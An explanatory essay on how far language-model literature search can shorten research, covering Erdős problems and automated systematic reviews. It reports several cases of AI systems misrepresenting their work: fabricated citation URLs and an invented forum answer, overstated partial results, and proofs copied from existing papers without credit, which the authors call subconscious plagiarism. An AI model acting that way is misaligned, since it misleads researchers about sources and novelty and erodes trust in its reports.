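# Can literature search alone speed up AI alignment research?

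## How a literature search can shorten research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. Its results are in papers, forum posts and comments, and anyone who starts a project has to find the relevant ones. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, now do much of this searching, far faster than people can. The question is how much research time this saves if nothing else changes.

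"Literature retrieval" here means finding, screening and summarising what others have already written. AI systems already do more than this. In *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) describe a progression from indexing and retrieval, through citation linking and summarising, to agents that design experiments and write whole papers. This section considers the case where only retrieval gets faster, while proofs, experiments, data collection, judging whether a result holds, and review by other researchers take as long as they did before. The search results may well change what the researcher decides to do next, and a good part of the possible gain comes from those changes.

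In the think-aloud study *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), participants reported finding papers faster and getting quick overviews, especially in fields new to them, but they still did the careful reading and critical evaluation themselves. Beneventano and colleagues give an engineering reason for a similar limit. Retrieved papers can support a claim about what the literature contains, but showing that a new method performs better requires running code.

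The task speed-up is how many times faster one step of research becomes, while the cycle speed-up is how many times faster the whole research cycle becomes, from choosing a question to having a checked answer. A tool can make one step a hundred times faster but barely shorten the cycle.

### How language-model search works

A keyword search returns documents that contain the words of the query, so it misses papers that use another name for the same idea. Search by meaning avoids this problem. Software converts the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a common measure of closeness, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same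 way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Current search agents add several steps to this. *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for AI research agents, describes one called PaperFinder. A language model identifies the criteria in the user's request and rephrases them several times, and the agent sends each version to a search engine that matches by meaning. The agent groups the returned snippets by paper, and a model sorts the papers into tiers of relevance. The agent then follows citations from the papers in the top two tiers, both to the papers they cite and to the papers that cite them. It writes new queries based on what it has found and repeats the process up to a fixed number of rounds. Repetition matters because a single query to a scholarly database usually misses much of the related work on a topic, as *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) points out.

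Many tools finish by answering the question directly. They open the full texts, rank passages by relevance to the question, and have a model write an answer that cites those passages.

A model that answers from its training data, without searching, relies on patterns in its parameters instead of a document. It can't draw on anything written after its training ended, and it can produce a plausible reference to a paper that never existed. A search at least returns something the researcher can open and check.

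Models that can search may still make up some of the web addresses they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses cited by ten models and agents, all with search available. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web. For four of the models, every dead address lacked a record, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of retrieving them. The archive is incomplete, so the figures are approximate, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of dead addresses fell below 1%. Someone still has to spend time checking whether the linked pages support the claims.

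### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how good a search is. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant. Suppose 20 relevant papers exist on a question, and a search returns 25 papers, 15 of them relevant. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The researcher discards the ten irrelevant papers and never learns about the five relevant ones that the search missed.

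A wider search usually raises recall and lowers precision. If it returned 200 papers, including 19 of the 20 relevant ones, recall would rise to 95% but precision would fall to 9.5%, and a person would have to screen out 181 irrelevant papers. Much of the benefit of language models is that they can screen all 200 in minutes, which makes the wider search practical.

Precision is easy to measure by checking whether the returned papers are relevant. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the relevant papers, which nobody has for most questions. Evaluators often use the reference lists of human authors instead, so the recall they measure depends on whose list they use. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* argues that these lists are not ground truth, because authors tend to cite people close to them in the co-author network. A search tool gets no credit for finding a good paper from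 a more distant group if the list omits it.

### Three ways of saving time

Better literature search can shorten research by making the search itself faster, by finding an existing answer that makes the project unnecessary, or by showing the researcher a better method to start from. All three happen in practice, in fields from mathematics to machine learning, but the time saved is calculated differently for each.

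The effect of a faster search step depends on how large that step was to begin with. Call the length of the old cycle 1, and let *s* be the share of it that goes to literature work. If that work becomes *k* times faster, it now takes *s/k*, while everything else still takes 1 − *s*. Hence:

cycle speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s/k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, from a 1967 argument about adding processors to a computer, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people do with AI. With *s* = 0.15 and *k* = 10, the cycle speed-up is 1.16, and even an infinitely fast search would raise it only to 1/0.85, or 1.18. With *s* = 0.9 and *k* still at 10, the speed-up is 5.3. The gain therefore depends heavily on *s*, and once *k* reaches ten or so, raising it further adds little unless literature work fills most of the cycle.

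The formula assumes that research steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same calculation to chip design, warns that real workflows are not serial. If someone reads papers while an experiment runs, reading faster doesn't save any calendar time, because they still have to wait for the experiment to finish.

The highest figures for *k* come from single tasks. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites PaperQA2, a literature agent that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes each. Human editors report spending 10 to 40 hours on such an article, so the agent was 75 to 300 times faster. But of eight senior biomedical researchers consulted for the same study, five thought a hundredfold speed-up of literature work was too high for a project they had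 led, even with far more capable AI. The other three found it plausible.

A case closer to ordinary research gives a much lower number. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists wrote a review of the stability of a major system of Atlantic Ocean currents, using an AI assistant that searched, drafted and revised. The work took 46.5 person-hours. The participants estimated afterwards that it would normally take 100 to 200, which puts *k* between about 2 and 4. There was no control group, and the assistant did a good deal of drafting as well as retrieval. It could also draw on about 1,660 papers that the organisers had collected beforehand. On the other hand, the scientists wrote most of the final text, and the hours include the checking and rewriting they did inside the tool, though perhaps not proofreading they did elsewhere.

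The calculation of *k* should include those hours of checking. If a search takes ten hours by hand and six minutes by machine, but the researcher then spends two hours verifying the results, the task speed-up is just under 5, not 100.

### How much of research is literature work

The share *s* ought to be an easy number to look up. It isn't.

The most direct figure comes from a survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, in which eight researchers each broke down one finished project by stage. Together the projects lasted 579 months, of which literature review and related work took 23, or about 4%. The share was below 6% in every project. At 4%, even instant search would shorten a three-year project by only about six weeks. However, eight people's memories of long projects are thin evidence. The survey also had separate categories for interpreting results and writing manuscripts, which involve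 reading as well.

Surveys of the working week suggest a larger share. Times Higher Education's *Do researchers trust each other's work?* (2019) reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which researchers spent an average of 4 hours 8 minutes a week searching for articles and 5 hours 18 minutes reading them. Information Today Europe's *How researchers discover, read and use scholarly literature* reports a roughly similar reading time from a 2018 international survey, 234 hours a year, or about four and a half hours a week.

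Turning hours into a share requires the length of the working week, and the sources have to come from different populations. Professors in the United States expect to work about 50 hours a week, according to *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023). *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) uses the same survey and finds that only about 20 of those hours go to research, with teaching, administration and fundraising taking most of the rest. The share *s* ranges from 8% to 47%, depending on which of these two totals is the divisor and whether reading counts.

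| What counts as literature work | Share *s* | Cycle speed-up at *k* = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature stage of eight biomedical projects (Hebenstreit and colleagues) | 4% | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Searching, out of a 50-hour week | 8% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Searching and reading, out of a 50-hour week | 19% | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Searching, out of 20 research hours | 21% | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Searching and reading, out of 20 research hours | 47% | 1.74 | 1.89 |

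The bottom row is almost certainly too optimistic. It assumes that all reading is for research rather than teaching, and that careful reading, which the participants in the think-aloud study did themselves, also becomes ten times faster.

The Elsevier figures are also weak. According to phys.org's summary, *Results* (2019), the company sent 105,418 invitations and got 1,450 answers, a response rate of about 1.4%. People who feel they have too many papers to read may well be more likely to answer a survey about it. Elsevier also sells tools for finding papers, and Times Higher Education notes its interest in showing academics as overwhelmed. In a newer Elsevier survey, summarised in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026), 61% of researchers use AI to find and summarise new studies and 58% say AI saves them time, but the survey doesn't give the number of hours saved.

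Two studies of computing researchers give no separate figure for time spent on literature work. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, asked 31 doctoral students in computer systems how they divide their time. Algorithm design took 21.5% and evaluation 20.1%, but literature work was not listed as a separate stage. Owen's interviews (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, suggest one likely reason. His eight interviewees described planning as quick and coding and debugging as slow, but planning overlapped so much with studying other people's work that he could not estimate how long planning took.

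The surveys of the working week count only working time, but a research cycle also includes waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Work on the literature therefore takes up a smaller share of calendar time than of working time. This may partly explain why its share was so low in the eight biomedical projects, which were measured in months from the first idea to publication.

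On this evidence, a faster search step would shorten a typical project by between a few percent and a fifth. I would be surprised by a larger reduction, except in work that consists mostly of reading.

### Finding an answer that already exists

A literature search before a project starts can show that the project is unnecessary. Researchers use searches this way. In interviews on animal-to-human drug development for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), checking whether proposed research duplicates existing work came up as a separate purpose of searching.

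Suppose a field plans 100 projects of equal size, 10 of which would unknowingly repeat published work. If searches find the earlier work in half of those cases (a recall of 50%), researchers drop five projects and carry out 95. If recall rises to 90%, they drop nine and carry out 91. The improvement saves four projects and lets the field finish its list about 4% faster. In general, better search saves *N* × *d* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) projects, where *N* is the number of planned projects, *d* is the share that are duplicates, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the recall before and after the improvement.

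That expression depends on how often people repeat each other's work and how often they currently fail to notice, not on *s* or *k*. *d* might be near zero in a field with a well-indexed literature, but could be much higher in one where results are scattered and researchers keep renaming concepts.

The saving is also very uneven. A literature search may cut a year of work to an afternoon in the four projects it helps, but it saves no time in the other 91. The average gain can therefore be small even when a few rediscoveries are dramatic, so one cannot estimate it from those anecdotes.

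The example leaves out some drawbacks. Somebody has to recognise that the old result answers the new question, which can be hard if the notation or vocabulary has changed. Repeating a study is also valuable where the first result was shaky. If a search tool wrongly persuades researchers that four original projects have been done before, the calculated saving in effort is the same, but the field loses four results.

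### Starting from a better method

The speed-up formula assumes that the work outside the literature step stays the same, but that work changes when a researcher finds a better method in an old paper.

Suppose a project takes twelve months, with two spent on reading and ten on experiments, and four of those ten go to an approach that an earlier paper had shown to fail. Making the reading instantaneous would cut the project to ten months, a cycle speed-up of 1.2. Finding that one paper at the start would cut it to eight months, a speed-up of 1.5, even if the reading and the remaining experiments took as long as before, because the four months of failed experiments would be skipped.

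A literature search may therefore speed up experimental work most by helping researchers choose a method. This gain is also the hardest to measure, because nobody observes the project that would have gone ahead without the paper. Estimating it requires comparing similar researchers, or similar AI agents, with and without access to the literature.

A search can also mislead a researcher. In the climate review, the assistant's draft claimed full scientific consensus that the Atlantic currents had weakened. The scientists removed the claim and added evidence the draft had missed, from ocean measurements suggesting that the circulation had been more stable than previously thought. Buck and colleagues report that 31% of the scientists agreed that the AI draft had anchored their thinking, while 23% disagreed. These scientists were experts who could recognise a bad summary, but someone new to the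 topic might have planned a year's work around it.

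## Mathematics: solved Erdős problems found in old papers

In mathematics, the best-documented time savings from language-model search come from finding that a problem has already been solved, and many of them involve problems posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers and posed problems in many of them and in letters to colleagues. Some of these problems became central to number theory and combinatorics, while others attracted almost no attention. For decades nobody had a full list of the problems or their solutions.

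Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he meant it for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems others had solved. Each problem has a page that gives its status and, since August 2025, has allowed comments. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

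"Open" on this site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke read the label as a sign that at least one professional has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that it had already been solved in a published paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős".

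### The October 2025 searches

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney came across problem 339, which looked too easy to still be unsolved. Suppose that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most *r* members of some set *A*. The problem is whether the numbers that are sums of exactly *r* different members of *A* must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that, for problems like this, he used to search Google until he found a reference. This time he gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, and the first query returned a published solution. Finding it by hand would have been slow, because Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper.

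Sawhney then teamed up with Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, to run the same search on every problem labeled "open". They used the same prompt each time, with a link to the problem or a screenshot and an instruction to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They sent many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the responses. Their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists published solutions to ten problems, partial results on ten more and a misprint in the statement of another. They saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated the significance of partial results.

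Sellke posted that GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", in a post he later deleted. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder, and many readers took it to mean that the model had written ten new proofs. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found references to existing solutions. The episode is therefore good evidence about literature retrieval but almost no evidence about proving theorems.

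### Why earlier searches had failed

Problem 515, from 1961, is a good example of a problem whose answer keyword searches don't find. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of a complex number that have a derivative everywhere, such as polynomials and the exponential function. If an entire function *f* is not a polynomial, is there a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every λ > 0?

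A 1984 paper settles this without mentioning Erdős or the problem. It studies integrals of *e*^(−*F*), where *F* is a subharmonic function, meaning its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. If *f* is entire, log|*f*| is subharmonic, and so is λ log|*f*|. Setting *F* = λ log|*f*| turns *e*^(−*F*) into |*f*|^(−λ), so Erdős's question is a special case of the 1984 result.

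The paper and the problem share hardly any vocabulary. The problem's most distinctive feature is an integral, which is hard to type into a search box. The paper never cites Erdős, so following citations to him doesn't lead to it. Confirming the match also took careful reading. Wherever *f* is zero, log|*f*| is minus infinity, so the result applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows such points. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that made the definition clear. Later, GPT-5 found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

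For Problem 1043, the obstacle was instead that the answer was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by the mathematician Pommerenke. Even the paper's review in MathSciNet, a standard database of mathematical reviews, does not mention it. The comment relies on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check the argument.

In one case, GPT-5 added a small piece of mathematics to what it found, without being asked. Problem 750 is to find a certain kind of infinite graph in which any *m* points include at least (½ − ε)*m* with no edges between them. A 1982 paper had shown how to find a bipartite subgraph with (1 − ε)*m* points, meaning that the points split into two sides with no edges inside either side. GPT-5 pointed out that the larger side has at least half of these points, which is enough for the partial result on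 Bloom's site. The step is easy, but an ordinary search engine could not have supplied it, so this case went slightly beyond retrieval.

### DeepMind's test on 700 problems

The October searches looked only for existing solutions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind used an agent named Aletheia that could either find a published solution or write its own. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

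Aletheia wrote an answer to each problem. Its built-in checker, which worked in ordinary language instead of formal logic, passed 212 answers as possibly correct. A team of mathematicians, most not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly removed the answers with errors. That left 27 for the specialists, who consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. The other 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

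| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI checker | 212 |
| Answers with a definite human verdict | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and on the intended question | 13 |
| Of these, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of these, apparently new | 4 |

The number fell from 63 to 13 because in 50 cases Aletheia had correctly answered a question that Erdős didn't mean to ask, often a trivial one. The team had not given the agent the site's conventions, so it sometimes chose the wrong one of a term's two standard meanings. In other cases the website or Erdős had stated the problem badly. For example, the site copied Problem 75 faithfully from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated his own question.

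An earlier count had five new answers and eight known ones, but Feng and colleagues reclassified one new answer as known on 5 February 2026, leaving four apparently new answers and nine known ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives the earlier figures. Aletheia had cited a published solution for five of the nine known answers. For the other four, it wrote out an argument, and people found the earlier solution afterwards. Two of the four apparently new answers settle only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the four would merit a research paper alone.

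The slowest step for the experts was the last one, checking whether a solution was already in print and whether it addressed the intended question. Feng and colleagues had not expected this. At one point they had nine apparently new answers, but the count fell to five and then four because of what they found in the literature, not because of mistakes in the proofs. They don't report how many hours each step took, so their study ranks the steps but doesn't give each one's share of the total time.

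It makes sense that this step took longest, since someone trying to show that no earlier solution exists has no natural place to stop, whereas someone looking for one can stop on finding it. The earlier solution might also be somewhere other than a journal. The team later found most of the solution to problem 659 in a 2014 blog post. For problem 935, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction in a comment on the page for problem 367 a few weeks before the run.

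### Subconscious plagiarism

Aletheia's answer to problem 1089 raises another difficulty, which is that the same question can be studied in a different form. Erdős considered the smallest number of points in *d*-dimensional space that guarantees at least *n* different distances between them, and asked how this number grows with *d*. In 1981 Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai were studying how large a set of points can be if it has at most *s* different distances. Specialists call such a set an *s*-distance set. If the largest set with at most *n* − 1 distances has *M* points, then *M* + 1 points guarantee *n* distances, so the two questions are the same. For fixed *n* ≥ 2, the answer grows like *d*^(*n*−1)/(*n* − 1)!.

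The Bannais settled this in a remark, apparently unaware that it answered Erdős's question. A search for "distinct distances" and "Erdős" would probably miss the remark, because it is about *s*-distance sets and the paper mentions neither term. Scientific American credits Google's Gemini, the model family Aletheia runs on, with finding the remark, but Feng and colleagues say their human experts found it after Aletheia had produced its solution.

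The agent's log shows that it never opened the 1981 paper, though the sequel appears in the log many times. Feng and colleagues think the model very likely absorbed the result in training and reproduced it without identifying the source, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". This can't explain Problem 935, because van Doorn wrote his comment after the model's training data ended and the agent had not opened the page. The team needed the logs and the training cutoff date to distinguish the two cases, because the finished proofs alone weren't enough. Most users of commercial models don't have full logs.

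The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe a similar case in the same collection as Sawhney and Sellke. They asked GPT-5 for the minimum number of checks that a certain kind of error-detecting code needs when it is built from a graph with *n* points. After several wrong arguments, one of which relied on an invented forum answer, the model proved that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction that needs exactly that many. They were delighted, but later learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had posted the same bound nearly three years earlier, and that his proof that this many checks are necessary was the same as GPT-5's.

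Afterwards they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper. Asking this first might have saved them the whole project. This was only one query, made when they already knew what to look for, but it may matter that they had first asked the model for the answer and only later asked what it knew.

In these cases a correct proof did not mean the result was new, and formal verification would not have shown whether it was. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that nobody has proved it before. Comparing a theorem with Mathlib, the main library of proofs in Lean, can't settle this either, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), because most published mathematics isn't in the library. *Beyond Correctness* also reports more blatant copying in a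 test on unpublished problems contributed by research mathematicians. In several cases, AI systems solved a problem by translating an existing proof line by line, keeping its notation, without citing it.

### Results announced as new

Early on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for problem 333 on Bloom's site. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found the published solution earlier that month, but DeepMind had not released the results. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice, and he asked the site's other users to put more effort into searching the literature.

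Problem 397 misled more people. The problem is to determine whether a certain equation between products of binomial coefficients has only finitely many solutions. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and other people later got the same one using GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a system that writes proofs in Lean. The question turned out to be almost the same as one from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which someone on a forum for competition problems had called "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records the near-match with the test question.

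The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* counted its entries up to 30 June 2026, when updates stopped. For 57 problems, AI had produced a result with little human involvement and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For another 24, someone found comparable earlier work only after the AI produced its result. So about three in ten of these seemingly independent results had a precedent, and the true share may be higher because people could still find earlier work for some of the 57.

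The wiki also records incorrect, partial and unverified attempts, so not all of the 57 are full solutions. People added entries selectively and did not count every attempt, so nobody can work out from the wiki how often a model fails.

Even people who check that a problem is new can miss earlier work on it. In February 2026, a group of leading mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems for AI systems in a project named First Proof. They had first tested the problems on language models to check that no answers were available. A partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, who had set it.

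### From search to direct proof

According to Scientific American, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly through literature search. That is about 25 a month, compared with between five and six a month from the start of 2024 to August 2025, when 111 problems changed status. This is a large increase, more than fourfold, but search doesn't account for all of it. The 100 include some new proofs, and far more people were working on the list by then.

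Direct proof soon became more important. In May 2026, a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. That month, OpenAI also published a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, resolves Erdős problems 146 and 180.

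OpenAI's release in October 2026 was much larger. It contained 719 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, each of which can include several proofs of a result as well as its consequences. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and selected from the output. Most results came from the same procedure, which averaged three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts because they shared a sign error.

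The hardest problems on Bloom's list are still difficult for AI. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 of them that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.

### Does cheap proof make search less useful?

If a model can prove a theorem in three hours, someone who only needs the answer has less reason to look for an old proof. A mathematician who needs a small lemma can ask the model for a proof and check it, and the lemma is just as useful if somebody has already published it.

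However, a search is usually much cheaper than an attempted proof. GPT-5 Pro found the solution to problem 339 in one query. DeepMind's agent cost a few hundred dollars per problem in May and solved only one in every 39 problems. If that was the average across all attempts, each solution cost more than $10,000. Searching first will still make sense when prices fall, because an attempted proof may fail however long it runs, and a published proof usually comes with some evidence that it is correct.

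Researchers who want to add to what the field knows need to check whether a result is new, and that checking is harder to keep up with when proofs are easy to produce. If an expert needs four hours per result, checking OpenAI's 372 families would take about 1,500 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work, while the model can work on many problems at once. The four hours are an assumption, as Feng and colleagues give no figure, but a person would have to be very quick to keep pace. Bloom describes a related problem on his site, where people post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI wrote and checked and no human has read.

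Much of the check is literature retrieval, so better search should help. After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others began to record on the site when searches using language models had found no existing solution. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the solution is probably not in print.

How much the certificate is worth depends on recall. Let *p* be the chance, before the search, that an apparently new result is already in print, and let *r* be the recall of the search. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists is

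*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Five of Aletheia's nine apparently new answers turned out to be in the literature already, so *p* = 0.5 is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an answer to this kind of problem has been published. At 50% recall, a search that finds nothing still leaves a one in three chance that the result has been published. At 90% recall, the chance is one in eleven. Nobody has measured the recall of these searches, and they are most likely to miss obscure remarks in unfamiliar vocabulary.

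Open questions beyond the Erdős problems have also turned out to have published answers. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes an AI system that collected open questions from papers on Banach spaces, a branch of analysis, and tried to answer them. It recorded 126 full solutions and about twice as many questions that the literature had already settled, either directly (140) or through results that implied the answer (116). The literature searches were not exhaustive, so some of the 126 may not be new either.

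Both collections consist of questions that somebody wrote down and may then have forgotten. AI systems tend to solve the easy ones first, and other people are most likely to have solved those already. Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely publish results that are redundant in this way. The share of duplicated projects in ordinary mathematics is therefore probably much lower than these figures suggest, and searching for existing answers would save correspondingly less effort.

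### Time saved in ordinary mathematical work

None of these studies measured how much faster mathematicians work with better search. Sawhney and Sellke didn't time their searches against searches by hand, and there was no comparison group. Finding an old solution saves time only if someone would otherwise have worked on the problem. Sawhney and Sellke say mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on solved problems, but many of the problems were so obscure that hardly anyone was trying to solve them. The problems on Bloom's site are also unusually easy to search for, since each has a short, exact statement to paste into a prompt.

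Feng and colleagues are sceptical of claims that AI is "accelerating science" when the only evidence is a list of successes. Such claims leave out the hours people spend on wrong answers and on checking for possible plagiarism. In their own study, people had to go through 212 answers to get 13 useful ones, nine of which were already known.

In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives the most concrete estimate of time saved in everyday research. He wanted to know whether a certain set of functions was compact, which would have helped him prove that a sequence converged. GPT-5 gave him a proof in 22 seconds, using a lemma of Kolmogorov and Riesz that he had not heard of. He confirmed online that the lemma existed, and estimates that the answer saved him one to three hours.

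The hours didn't bring Gowers much closer to his goal. One of his research students noticed that the condition he had asked about was too strong to be useful. Gowers then asked about a weaker condition, and GPT-5 quickly offered a counterexample. He accepted it and began to doubt it only while writing up the episode. He says such models have helped him by saving a little time on steps he would soon have managed himself.

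A search can also change what mathematicians do next. In another case from the same collection, five researchers working on a problem in statistics had proved that a small set of points can approximate any convex set of a certain kind, coordinate by coordinate, to within a constant factor. Some of them gave GPT-5 the theorem and asked for similar results. After eight minutes it pointed to a paper from 2000 on optimisation with several competing goals, which looked so unrelated at first that they could have thought GPT-5 had made it up. The proof in that paper contained almost the same idea under another name, and the connection led them to extend their theorem to much finer approximations. Otherwise, they would have had to ask several experts and hope that one of them recognised the link. Finding the connection may be worth more than the few hours Gowers saved, but nobody knows how long the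 researchers would have taken to find the paper without GPT-5, or whether they would have found it.

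## Medicine: systematic reviews done by language models

A systematic review follows a fixed protocol to gather and assess all the trials on one medical question. Doctors and regulators rely on these reviews, and producing one is almost entirely literature retrieval. If faster literature work can greatly shorten any kind of research, it should shorten this kind. One group reports redoing 12 reviews in two days with language models. But people who timed reviews from start to finish found that the models saved about a quarter of the time in one case and no clear amount in another.

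### The steps of a review

The review team chooses a question and writes a protocol specifying which patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes count. It then searches several databases. Two or three people read the titles and abstracts of everything the search returns, which can be tens of thousands of papers. They read the promising papers in full to decide which to include. They extract the data from the included studies and rate each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely flaws in its design are to have distorted the result. Then they combine the findings, often in a meta-analysis, which pools the numbers statistically. They write the review and send it out for peer review.

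A systematic review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues (2025) give 15 months as typical in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency*. They add that authors finish only half of the reviews for Cochrane, the best-known publisher of health reviews, within two years of publishing the protocol.

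The database search itself is one of the cheaper steps. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2021) found that project management, study selection, data extraction and the appraisal of studies use the most resources, while writing the protocol, searching and retrieving papers take less time. The figures for single steps come from different kinds of review, so they don't add up to one neat breakdown:

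- **Screening.** In a 13-month project on children who take several medicines, described in *A transdisciplinary team approach to scoping reviews*, the team estimated that automated screening of titles and abstracts would have saved about 800 hours, or 30% of the total.
- **Data extraction.** This typically takes 20% of the time, according to *Toward Automated Data Extraction According to Tabular Data Structure*.
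- **Appraisal.** In environmental reviews, which average about 164 person-days, extraction and appraisal took as long as screening titles and abstracts or longer, according to a summary by SEI, the Stockholm Environment Institute.

A small team of experienced reviewers finished a systematic review in two weeks using automation tools that predate language models. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* gives the working time for each task, from 16 minutes for removing duplicate search results to 461 minutes for extracting data. Answering two rounds of peer reviewers' comments took about five more hours. So a skilled team can complete a review quickly without language models if the question is suitable.

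The wait for peer review limits how much the whole cycle can shrink. For reviews of animal studies, *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* reports a median of 11.5 months from start to submission and 16.2 months from start to publication. The difference between these medians gives a rough estimate of 4.7 months after submission. Even if all the work before submission took no time, the cycle speed-up to publication would be 16.2/4.7, or about 3.4. That is far above the ceilings for ordinary research projects and probably close to the most that literature retrieval can do for any field with conventional peer review.

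### otto-SR and the 12 reviews

The largest reported time saving comes from otto-SR, a workflow that Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and his colleagues first described in a preprint in June 2025. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a user uploads a list of citations, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into structured text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens the abstracts and full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. Much stronger models have come out since, so the same workflow could probably do better now.

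Cao and colleagues compared otto-SR with graduate-level researchers who worked in pairs, as reviewers usually do. The screening test used 32,357 citations from five reviews, and the extraction test used 4,495 data points from seven.

| Measure | otto-SR | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

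Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Specificity is the share of ineligible papers that the screener correctly rejects. Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 300 are eligible. At these rates, otto-SR would keep 290 of the 300 and wrongly let through about 204 others. The human pair would keep 245 and wrongly let through about 184. Both would leave a similar number of ineligible papers to remove, but the human pair would miss 55 eligible papers, compared with ten for otto-SR.

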